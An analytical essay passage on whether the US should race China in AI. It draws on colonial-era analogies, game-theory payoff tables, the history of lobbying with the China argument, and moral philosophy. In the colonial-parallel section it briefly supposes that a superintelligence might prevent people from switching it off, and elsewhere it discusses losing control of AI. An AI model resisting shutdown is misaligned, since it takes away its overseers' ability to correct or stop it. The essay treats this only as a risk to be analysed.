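People trust the United States somewhat more than China, but more people distrust the United States than trust it. The survey modestly supports the claim that a Chinese lead would be less welcome, but it does not support the idea that the world wants an American monopoly.

Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. Only 7% of Japanese adults and 13% of Americans trusted China on AI. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. But at least half the adults in each of those four countries also trusted the United States, so their answers do not show that they would prefer China to lead. Younger people often trusted China more. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 did, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

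Many respondents were probably rating the countries in general, since few people know much about American or Chinese AI regulation. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favourable opinion of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable opinion. The word "effectively" is also ambiguous, because someone might expect China to regulate AI effectively and still fear the result.

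Pew Research Center found that people were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China. Arguments about who should lead usually leave out national regulation, much as the 1961 ballot in British Cameroon left out independence.

Governments and their citizens may want different things. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up to a new Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI, and Xi promised developing countries training and other help. A government can join and still buy American technology, so joining does not show that it wants Chinese supremacy. The decision to join also represents only the government, as Mwanga's treaties represented only Mwanga. A president who wants cheap surveillance equipment may welcome a Chinese lead that his opponents have good reason to fear.

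## Does moving first hold a rival back or spur it on?

Russian ministers hoped that a march towards Afghanistan in 1878 would restrain Britain, but it helped bring a British army to Kabul. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, a term the scholar John Herz coined in 1950. A government that feels threatened raises troops or occupies a border province. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the government is acting out of fear, so it raises troops of its own in case of an attack. The first government then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

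Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Russia could not have attacked India with a fort on the Syr Darya, but it could at least have tried with the 12,000 men near Samarkand. In AI, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for the people who fix them can also find them for attackers, and a large data centre looks much the same whatever its owner means to do with it.

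As Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Jervis was explaining how states that want only security can still end up at war. His explanation does not cover a state that wants to expand. If Red, the imaginary empire across the border from Blue, takes whatever it safely can, Blue's garrisons may hold it back, while restraint may encourage it to advance. So Blue needs some idea of what Red wants before it can tell what effect moving first will have.

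### Two empires and a choice

Suppose Blue and Red each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to leave the kingdoms between them alone or start claiming them. If both hold back, they save money, avoid a quarrel and score 3 each. If only one claims them, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both claim them, they have to pay for garrisons along a tense new border, and score 1 each. Blue's score comes first in the table.

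| | Red holds back | Red claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Blue claims** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same payoffs for a race between two AI powers, and warn that little about the numbers is meaningful except their order. The numbers are only illustrative here too.

If Red holds back, Blue gets 4 by claiming and 3 by holding back. If Red claims, Blue gets 1 by claiming and 0 by holding back. Blue should therefore claim whatever Red does, and Red can reason in the same way. Both then claim and get 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A minister in Blue who believes in these payoffs does not need to know what Red intends, because it would not change his advice.

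The table leaves out the people of the kingdoms. Blue and Red might each get 3 because they left their neighbours independent, or because they signed a treaty that lets both of them bully the neighbours with little effort. The game can help test the effect premise, that moving first keeps the rival out rather than spurring it on, but it can't show that annexation is right.

### Adding the risk of disaster

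Now suppose the prize is superintelligence, and any race to build it risks disaster for both players. We can represent that risk by subtracting 1.5 from each player's score whenever at least one of them races.

| | Red holds back | Red races |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue holds back** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **Blue races** | 2.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If Red holds back, Blue now does better by holding back too, with 3 instead of 2.5. If Red races, Blue still does better by racing, because it loses 0.5 instead of 1.5. Let *q* be the chance that Red races. On average, Blue gets 3 − 4.5*q* by holding back and 2.5 − 3*q* by racing. Racing is better only if

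*q* > 1/3.

Blue's ministers now need to know what Red intends. A minister who thinks there is a 20% chance that Red will race should advise restraint, and one who thinks the chance is 50% should advise racing, even if they agree about the dangers of AI and the value of winning. They are also likely to have poor evidence for either figure.

The threshold depends on how bad the disaster is. If each player loses 3 instead of 1.5, Blue should race only if Red is more than two-thirds likely to race. If each loses less than 1, Blue should race however peaceful Red seems. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to stop stems from different estimates of this loss.

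The table also assumes that the deduction is the same whether one player races or both do. This fits the common view that if China is going to build dangerous AI anyway, the United States adds no danger by building it too. But two careless projects may be more dangerous than one. If each racer adds its own 1.5 to everyone's losses, Blue gains 1 and loses 1.5 by racing, whatever Red does, so it should hold back even if Red is certain to race.

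### A rival that is watching

In the game, both players choose at once, so Blue's choice cannot affect Red's, but real governments watch each other and can react. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Red will race if Blue holds back. That is above one-third, so Blue should race if its decision makes no difference to Red. But racing is worth only slightly more to Blue than holding back, 1.3 against 1.2. If Blue's racing makes Red more than about 43% likely to race, Blue does better to hold back. At 80%, Blue gets only 0.1 by racing. If Blue's head start instead persuades Red to give up, and the chance falls to 10%, Blue gets 2.2 by racing, against 1.2 by holding back.

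Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to spur a rival on, because it gives the rival a reason to fear domination and makes an agreement look hopeless. They think no rival is certain to race no matter what, so they don't say what a country should do if its rival were. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks an American Manhattan Project for AGI could start the race it was meant to answer.

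This is plausible, but it is a prediction about the Chinese leadership, whose internal papers are closed to researchers. Advocates of racing have at least given Beijing grounds for alarm. Amodei has published a hope that democracies will enjoy an "eternal 1991", and a Chinese official could easily infer that China is meant to take the place of the Soviet Union, which collapsed that year.

### Land runs out, but AI can be built twice

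When the Duala kings signed their treaty with the German traders in 1884, Britain lost its chance to claim Cameroon. Moving first worked because only one power could control the territory, although the loser could still claim land nearby, as Britain did in the Niger delta.

The first AGI would probably make the second easier to build. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that other countries would know AGI was possible, would gradually learn how to build it, and could borrow, steal or imitate the first system. It asks what the winner would do in the year or two before the others caught up. The United States could attack Chinese computers, bomb data centres, license its AI to China or simply enjoy the economic growth. If it is unwilling to use force and has no agreement to offer, it will lose its lead.

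Theft could shorten the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security. A company at level 5 can keep out the best-funded state spies, but in 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two on the atomic bomb, but its scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters has the finished product, though he still needs the chips to run it.

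Moving first in AI excludes a rival only if the lead is decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares the American atomic bomb, which left enemies with ordinary explosives, to the stealth bomber, which left them with slightly worse planes. AI has mostly been like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has weaker AI rather than none. On this view, talk of winning makes little sense unless one expects a sudden jump in capability.

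A lead might also become decisive without a sudden jump, if it grew large enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would be enough, noting that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have kept outsiders away with stone-age technology. The wars are better evidence than the island. India protects the islanders' isolation by law, so they have never had to resist a modern army determined to conquer them.

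These doubts change the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because it might not achieve dominance. That alone does not make restraint attractive. Without the deduction for disaster, Blue would still do as well by racing as by holding back if Red held back, and better by racing if Red raced. But if a lead is not decisive, the country left behind may be able to catch up. Suppose it therefore gets 1.5 instead of 0. Then Blue does as well by holding back as by racing if Red holds back, and better by holding back if Red races. Much of the pressure to race comes from giving the country left behind a payoff of 0, which makes more sense for a harbour than for a technology that both sides can have.

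### A colony could not take over London

Afghans destroyed a British garrison in Kabul, and many other peoples rebelled against their colonial rulers, but none of them threatened to conquer Britain. The closest colonial parallel to AI that escapes its owner's control may be the agent who exceeded his orders, like the one who offered Mwanga a flag after his company had told him to stay out of Uganda. But his superiors could recall him, whereas a superintelligence might prevent people from switching it off.

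Superintelligence would also be dangerous to everyone, including the country that lost the race. China therefore has reason to fear an American project even if it trusts every American involved, because an American company could lose control of superintelligence. By contrast, a German minister in 1890 could be fairly relaxed about Britain mismanaging Uganda.

It also gives both countries a reason to help each other. Rendall and colleagues say that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and think governments could share methods of controlling AI in the same way. Research on controlling AI largely avoids the security dilemma, because China would be safer if American AI were less likely to escape. But a government that can control its AI better can also put it to more military uses, so some of the dilemma remains.

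### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Someone might accept all of this and still think superintelligence is the exception, the one technology whose first owner could dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant this for the sake of argument, and also grant that governments understand it and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these two assumptions, which are supposed to justify a race, make racing extremely dangerous.

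The first danger is war, because China might attack American data centres if it expected American superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless. Katzke and Futerman think a race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, power supplies and staff would be very hard to conceal. Finally, China might expect to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

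Espionage makes this worse for the leader. If China can steal American work, it can keep up, and racing gives the United States no lasting lead. If China can't, it has a stronger reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A lead of a few months could become decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to test whether it still did what its makers wanted. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about people who dismiss the dangers of AI but insist on beating China. Coming second is tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology, but they should worry about controlling it if it is not. The third danger is that a small group of Americans would have power that nobody else in the country could check.

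Katzke and Futerman think that each side would lose so much in a race that it would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, both countries get a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival is more than about 89% likely to race.

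With such a large reward for restraint, the two countries would not need a perfect way of checking on each other. But the 10 is an assumption, and another of their examples shows how a government could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it should build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%. Nobody can estimate these values with much confidence, so it is unclear which example is closer to the real situation.

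Katzke and Futerman argue well against seeking permanent American dominance. Their argument is less effective against someone who, like Zuckerberg, only wants to stay six months ahead, because that person can reject their first assumption. But anyone who rejects it must also give up the most frightening reason for racing, that China would dominate everyone if it won.

Rendall and colleagues also name three risks, though slightly different ones: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. The first is the most awkward for people who want to win, because if the United States provokes China into an all-out effort, it could lose a race that China would not otherwise have entered. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman about war, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Still, a government might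 risk war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### If only one side holds back

The obvious objection to slowing down is that China might take advantage and keep going. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

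In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to ask when this objection is right. In the model, one of two countries is ahead, and each can race or pause. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether a country should race or pause depends on the size of the gap, the value of winning, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain the outcome of the race is.

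If losing control would be bad enough, both countries pause. If they fear it much less than defeat, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases in between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, as in the second table above. In other cases, the leader pauses for safety, since it would probably have won anyway, while the country behind sees its only chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is what the American Enterprise Institute fears.

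So the objection is correct under some conditions, and the question is whether they hold. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about the fears of the two governments, which are the fears that matter in the model. Trump has compared the fear of AI to a hoax, and an American poll is little evidence of Beijing's views. Two of the paper's authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers should not count for much.

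A country that does not race can still try to stop its rival. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with missile strikes as the last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but worry that a government could wrongly conclude that a data centre held a secret project and bomb it. The threat also illustrates the security dilemma, because a country that prepares to destroy its rival's data centres for its own security makes the rival feel less secure.

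If the United States did hold back alone, a few months would probably cost it little, but ten years could cost it the lead.

### Did export controls slow China or spur it on?

American restrictions on chip sales come closest to a real test. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It aimed to hold China back directly, whether or not American companies moved faster.

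American chip export controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. He had no obvious reason to overstate the policy's effect, though complaining might help get it changed. China would have some shortage of computing power even without the controls, because its chip factories were already behind Taiwan's in 2022.

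It is harder to tell whether the controls spurred China on. The Chinese government has put far more money into making its own chips. A national investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second and 344 billion in its third, in May 2024. But the first round was in 2014, eight years before the controls and four years before Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, so China wanted its own chip industry anyway. American pressure probably made it more determined, though the fund was already growing.

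The same caution applies to the phone that Huawei released in August 2023 with an advanced chip made in China, which many people took as proof that the controls had backfired. The chip's manufacturer, SMIC, had already made chips of a similar class for a bitcoin-mining machine, and analysts had found one in July 2022, before the controls began.

Beijing put Chinese chipmakers first when the United States approved sales of the H200, which is a better sign of a lasting reaction. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either. The loosening also makes the controls harder to judge, because Washington has never kept them strict long enough for a clean test.

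The controls seem to have slowed Chinese AI and strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, but there is little evidence that they have pushed the government to race for superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 may reasonably care more about the delay, since Chinese factories are unlikely to catch up by then. If it arrives in the 2040s, the bigger worry should be that the controls will have helped China build a chip industry that frees it from needing American chips.

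## Who gained from the argument?

Nvidia and Anthropic both say that the United States should beat China in AI, but each recommends the chip export policy that would help its own business. Nvidia, which designs chips, calls export controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", as Transformer reports. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies that are short of chips, wants tighter controls.

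A lot of money depends on who wins this dispute. When Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a multibillion-dollar charge for its inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

### Snyder's myths of empire

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder tried to explain why the great powers of the industrial age so often harmed themselves by expanding too far. He blamed the belief that a state can be safe only if it expands, and tested his explanation on Germany, Japan, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War.

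Several narrower beliefs support this one. Statesmen have thought that each conquest strengthens an empire and that the loss of one outpost may bring down the rest. They have made a forestalling argument, describing weak regions as rich prizes that their own country must take "lest they fall into the hands of opponents". They have also thought that attacking is easier than defending, and that threats make other countries give way.

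Snyder calls one result the paper tiger, an enemy believed to be both a mortal danger and too weak or timid to react. German naval strategists before 1914 expected Britain to use its fleet to cut off Germany's trade, but also to stand by while Germany built a fleet to match. Anyone who sees a rival this way has little reason to fear that moving first will provoke the rival to respond.

Snyder thinks these beliefs begin as justifications for policies that benefit small groups. Suppose annexing Orvane would cost each of the Blue empire's million taxpayers one crown and earn the ten owners of a trading company 50,000 crowns each. The empire would lose half a million crowns. But no taxpayer will study a distant harbour to save one crown, while the owners can afford to hire lobbyists and print pamphlets. The owners' agents live in Orvane, so the owners also know more about it than anyone else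 in Blue, and ministers who want to know whether Red is coming will probably ask them.

Ten people can't usually win a vote in parliament, so they trade support with other groups, which political scientists call logrolling. Say that 20 of Blue's 100 deputies support the company, 20 support the army, which wants a fort on Red's border, and 20 support landowners who want a tariff on Red's grain. Each proposal would fail by itself, but if the groups vote for one another's, all three pass with 60 votes. The deputies can defend the package by warning about Red, since a country at risk of war needs harbours, forts and its own food. The package also gives Red several new reasons to be hostile, although none of the deputies intended this.

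Germany before 1914 followed much the same pattern. Its landowners got grain tariffs that hurt Russian farmers, its navy and steelmakers got a battle fleet that alarmed Britain, and its army planned to attack France through Belgium. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, explains that no group in such a bargain really wants a war, but their demands combine into a more virulent ideology.

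Snyder thinks the people who spread these warnings often come to believe them, as does much of the public, and then find it hard to change course even when the policy is failing.

The theory explains how a false warning could spread, but a true warning would spread in the same way if it suited the same groups. This limit matters for AI, where critics have to show that the warning is false before calling it a myth.

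### Salisbury and the soldiers

In June 1877, when Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire, Salisbury, the minister for India, told an audience about a friend from the Cape Colony who was very worried that Russia's victories in Armenia threatened South Africa. The friend reasoned that Armenia was the key to Syria, Syria the key to Egypt, and Egypt the key to Africa. Salisbury advised his listeners to question anyone who talked about indirect British interests, because otherwise the country might "go to war against a nightmare". The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury on Political Geography* printed the story and blamed such fears on ignorance, arguing that most English people had no idea how far Russia was from India or how hard the country between them was to cross. Such ignorance can help interested parties, since a lobbyist can more easily alarm an audience that doesn't know the geography.

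Snyder uses Salisbury as an example of a sceptic who gave in. In his account, even Salisbury accepted that a few French explorers at Fashoda might dam the Nile and so ruin Egypt, lose Britain the Suez Canal and India, and wreck the British economy. But officials' papers on East Africa from 1884 to 1895 give little support to the idea that fear of a dam drove British policy there, so this may not be the best example of a myth determining policy.

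Soldiers had their own reasons to favour expansion, because a campaign could bring an officer promotion and fame. They also had a professional habit of looking for dangers. In March 1890 Sir Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, wanted to occupy Tokar, a Mahdist-held grain-growing district near the Red Sea. Baring represented Britain in Egypt and largely directed the Egyptian government. Salisbury, now prime minister, was reluctant, and replied that once a government allows an advance, its officers can always discover another danger just beyond the area it has assigned to them, and can dismiss any objection as "civilian ignorance". In a later private letter about some forts on the Arabian coast, he told Cromer that soldiers, if they had their way, would insist on "garrisoning the moon in order to protect us from Mars", and advised him not to be too impressed by what they said about strategic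 importance.

The soldiers were right about Tokar, though. Sir Francis Grenfell, who commanded the Egyptian army, said it could take the district without British troops or much expense. Salisbury gave way in February 1891, and about 2,000 men captured Tokar within two weeks, with ten killed.

Events on the Nile seem to give better support to Salisbury's worry that one advance would lead to another. In March 1896 his government ordered an advance into the Sudan, partly to help Italy after its defeat at Adwa. Some people in London wanted only a demonstration a short way beyond the frontier. The army went on to take Dongola that year and Khartoum in 1898. But Cromer, a civilian, shared the soldiers' wish to go further, and thought it made no sense to start unless Britain meant to reach Khartoum eventually.

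Cromer had also defended the 1882 occupation of Egypt with a forestalling argument. In *Modern Egypt*, Cromer (1908) wrote that Britain had drifted into doing what was right and "also most in accordance with British interests". One reason he gave was that Britain could not let any other power's troops occupy Egypt. He had spent 24 years running the country by the time the book was published, so he was judging his own career. He also wrote that Britain had been unable to get France or Italy to join in, so the most obvious rivals had not been eager to send troops.

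### Lobbying with the China argument

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through almost a decade of lobbying. It draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

Technology companies first used the argument to resist regulation of their existing businesses. In April 2018 Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He had also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would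 strengthen Chinese companies, according to notes that an Associated Press photographer captured.

In 2021, when Congress was considering antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies, 12 former national security officials told its leaders in a letter that the bills could help China. Politico found that all 12 had ties to those companies or to organisations they funded.

By 2024 opponents of state AI regulation were using the argument. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them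 for anything risky. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument worked.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Despite the advertisements, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a campaign fund, Leading the Future, which has raised more than $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose policies that it says help China.

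The demand for a moratorium shows how much one must assume to argue against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) points out that even if China is a real rival, giving up safety rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. He thinks all three assumptions are false. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models' test scores, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That drop exaggerates how close the models are if the tests have become too easy. His argument is stronger when he asks supporters of deregulation to show that the rules cause long delays.

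Companies have also used the argument to ask for money. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the idea of an arms race was used first to support deregulation and then to support industrial policy. The government set out to use AI widely and clear the way for new infrastructure, both of which the industry was lobbying for, and to restrict China's supply of chips.

Defence contractors did especially well. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose head says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies might have won these contracts without the warnings, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy software.

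OpenAI made the most detailed requests in its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in every proposal. It wanted data centres built faster, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. These requests would benefit different parts of the business, and the threat from China gave officials one reason to grant them all. Blue's deputies used Red in the same way to defend a harbour, a fort and a tariff, although they were trading votes rather than compiling one organisation's requests.

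### Testing sincerity

**Does the speaker lose anything?** A warning is more believable from someone who loses by giving it. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, and Amodei says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Its support for chip controls adds less to its credibility, because the controls cost Nvidia money and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

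Investments are harder to interpret. After publishing his warning about China, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies and now manages more than $1.5 billion. His investments show that he sincerely expects a boom in AI. But the boom would enrich him whether or not China was racing, so the fund reveals little about what he thinks of China.

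**Did the speaker want the same policy before the rival appeared?** Mackinnon sought a concession in East Africa in 1878, before any European rival had appeared there, so the rival cited in his company's 1892 pamphlet could not have been his original reason for wanting land there. The British government did better on this test because it blocked him in 1878.

OpenAI does poorly because its reasons for wanting the same things changed. Altman wanted a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, with Google in mind as the rival. By 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he was telling American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". More than a year before its Action Plan comments, OpenAI told a committee of the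 British House of Lords that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted work, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression.

Someone can fail this test and still be sincere. A merchant may have wanted Orvane's harbour for years and then notice that Red really is massing troops.

**Does the speaker act as though the danger were real?** A government that says a rival will attack within months should not be selling that rival cannon. The answer depends on which danger the speaker means. Zuckerberg has warned about China while releasing models that Chinese engineers can download. This makes little sense if he fears that China will catch up, but more sense if he fears that the rest of the world will build on Chinese models instead of Meta's.

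### Selling H200 chips to China

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Letting China buy H200 chips in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds is hard to reconcile with the claim that "whoever wins AI wins". Chips are what China lacks most, and a government that expected the winner to dominate the world would not sell them to its rival. Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, cites an estimate that the United States will produce computing capacity equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. He thinks the American advantage will last only if government policy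 preserves it. A large order of H200s could give Chinese companies more computing power than Huawei makes in a year.

But some officials had a different danger in mind. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. He thought it better to let Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to build its own. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting American AI around the world as the administration's new priority, one that serves "grander imperial ambitions" than the chip controls did.

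Selling the chips was reasonable on Sacks's view. Beijing may have agreed that the sales would keep China dependent, since it told its companies to hold off buying. But this view makes the danger much smaller. If the contest is over customers, a country that comes second loses sales and influence, and can try to win them back with a better product. That may justify promoting exports, but it is a poor reason to drop safety rules and does not justify talk about the survival of the free world.

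The sales could also have come from a divided government, in which some people feared Chinese superintelligence but others won the argument about chips. The sales are evidence about what American officials believed, but very little evidence about what China would do with the chips.

### Interested people can be right

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that many prominent promoters of the race stand to gain from it through investments and looser regulation. Their warnings are weaker evidence for that reason, though they may still be right.

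A warning from someone who stands to gain by it can be much weaker evidence than one from someone who doesn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Red is about to invade Orvane. The director of the trading company would raise the alarm 95% of the time if Red were coming and 90% of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise the listener's estimate to only about 31%. A retired consul with nothing to gain would raise the alarm 60% of the time if Red were coming and 10% of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate from 30% to 72%.

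So it matters that people with less to gain also give the warning. Biden administration officials privately told Axios that they had designed every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Their chip controls cost one of America's most valuable companies a lot of money, which would be surprising if the industry had simply bought the policy. Legislators press for enforcement too. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a hearing that April at which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the smuggling of AI chips "a pervasive threat".

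These people are closer to the consul than to the director, but they are not fully independent. Politicians can win votes by being tough on China, and officials often get their information from the industry. In 2021 a commission warned Congress about Chinese AI and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its members included several industry insiders. Officials who repeat that commission's warning add little independent evidence.

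Some companies have also supported restrictions on themselves. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, although it would have freed Anthropic from state laws. He still thinks China is dangerous, which shows that a person can take that threat seriously without using it to oppose every rule.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which has taken a side in the dispute over chips, and Abiri teaches law at Peking University. Both are good reasons to check the critics' claims against other evidence, as one would check Nvidia's.

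## If the rival is real and worse, is taking power justified?

Suppose an interested party is right this time. Red's regiments are marching on Orvane, Red will treat the people there worse than Blue would, and Blue can keep Red out by annexing the kingdom first. It may still be wrong for Blue to annex it. Most people think there are things they should refuse to do even if somebody else will then do them, but it is hard to explain why, especially when refusing makes the outcome worse.

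### A job in a weapons laboratory

Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* (1973) describes a chemist named George who has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

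The colleague is making a forestalling argument, and in the story its rival and comparison premises are true. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), course notes from Pomona College, explains his complaint as the claim that utilitarianism makes us responsible for too much.

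On this view, Blue would be responsible for annexing Orvane, and Red for invading it, even if Blue could have stopped the invasion. That is a reason for Blue to stay out, but refusing to act can harm other people. George's refusal costs his own family an income. If Blue's ministers refuse to annex Orvane for the sake of their consciences, its people suffer Red's invasion, and they could fairly ask why the ministers' consciences matter so much.

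Williams's other example is closer to the case a minister would like to make. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot to discourage protest. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams left open whether Jim should do it, but denied that the answer was obvious. The captives and the villagers, however, understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept. A minister who compares himself to Jim needs to show that the people of Orvane have asked for his help.

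Williams also considered whether George might set a bad precedent, and decided that his situation wasn't public enough for the question to arise. It does arise when a government annexes a country, because other governments will know about it and can usually copy the justification.

George's case is closer to joining an AI company than to founding one. He would fill a vacancy that somebody was going to fill anyway. The argument George's colleague made therefore also works for a researcher who joins an AI company because a less careful person would otherwise take the post. It doesn't work for the founders of a new company, because they are opening another laboratory.

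### The bandits and the beans

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, was more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences. He discussed "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act matters little. He thought it was very hard to dispute for anyone who decides moral questions mainly by consequences.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one bowl, he would deprive one villager of lunch. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. Each can say that he did no villager any noticeable harm, but all the lunches are gone. Under what Glover called the Principle of Divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. A hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers adds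 up to one lunch, so spreading out the theft doesn't excuse any of the bandits.

This principle applies when the effects of people's acts add up. It doesn't help George, because his research would replace the other chemist's, not add to it. Annexing Orvane is similar, since one empire replaces the other. Building AI is often more like stealing the beans. If several companies are speeding up the field, each is responsible for part of the speedup, even if none of them could slow the field much alone.

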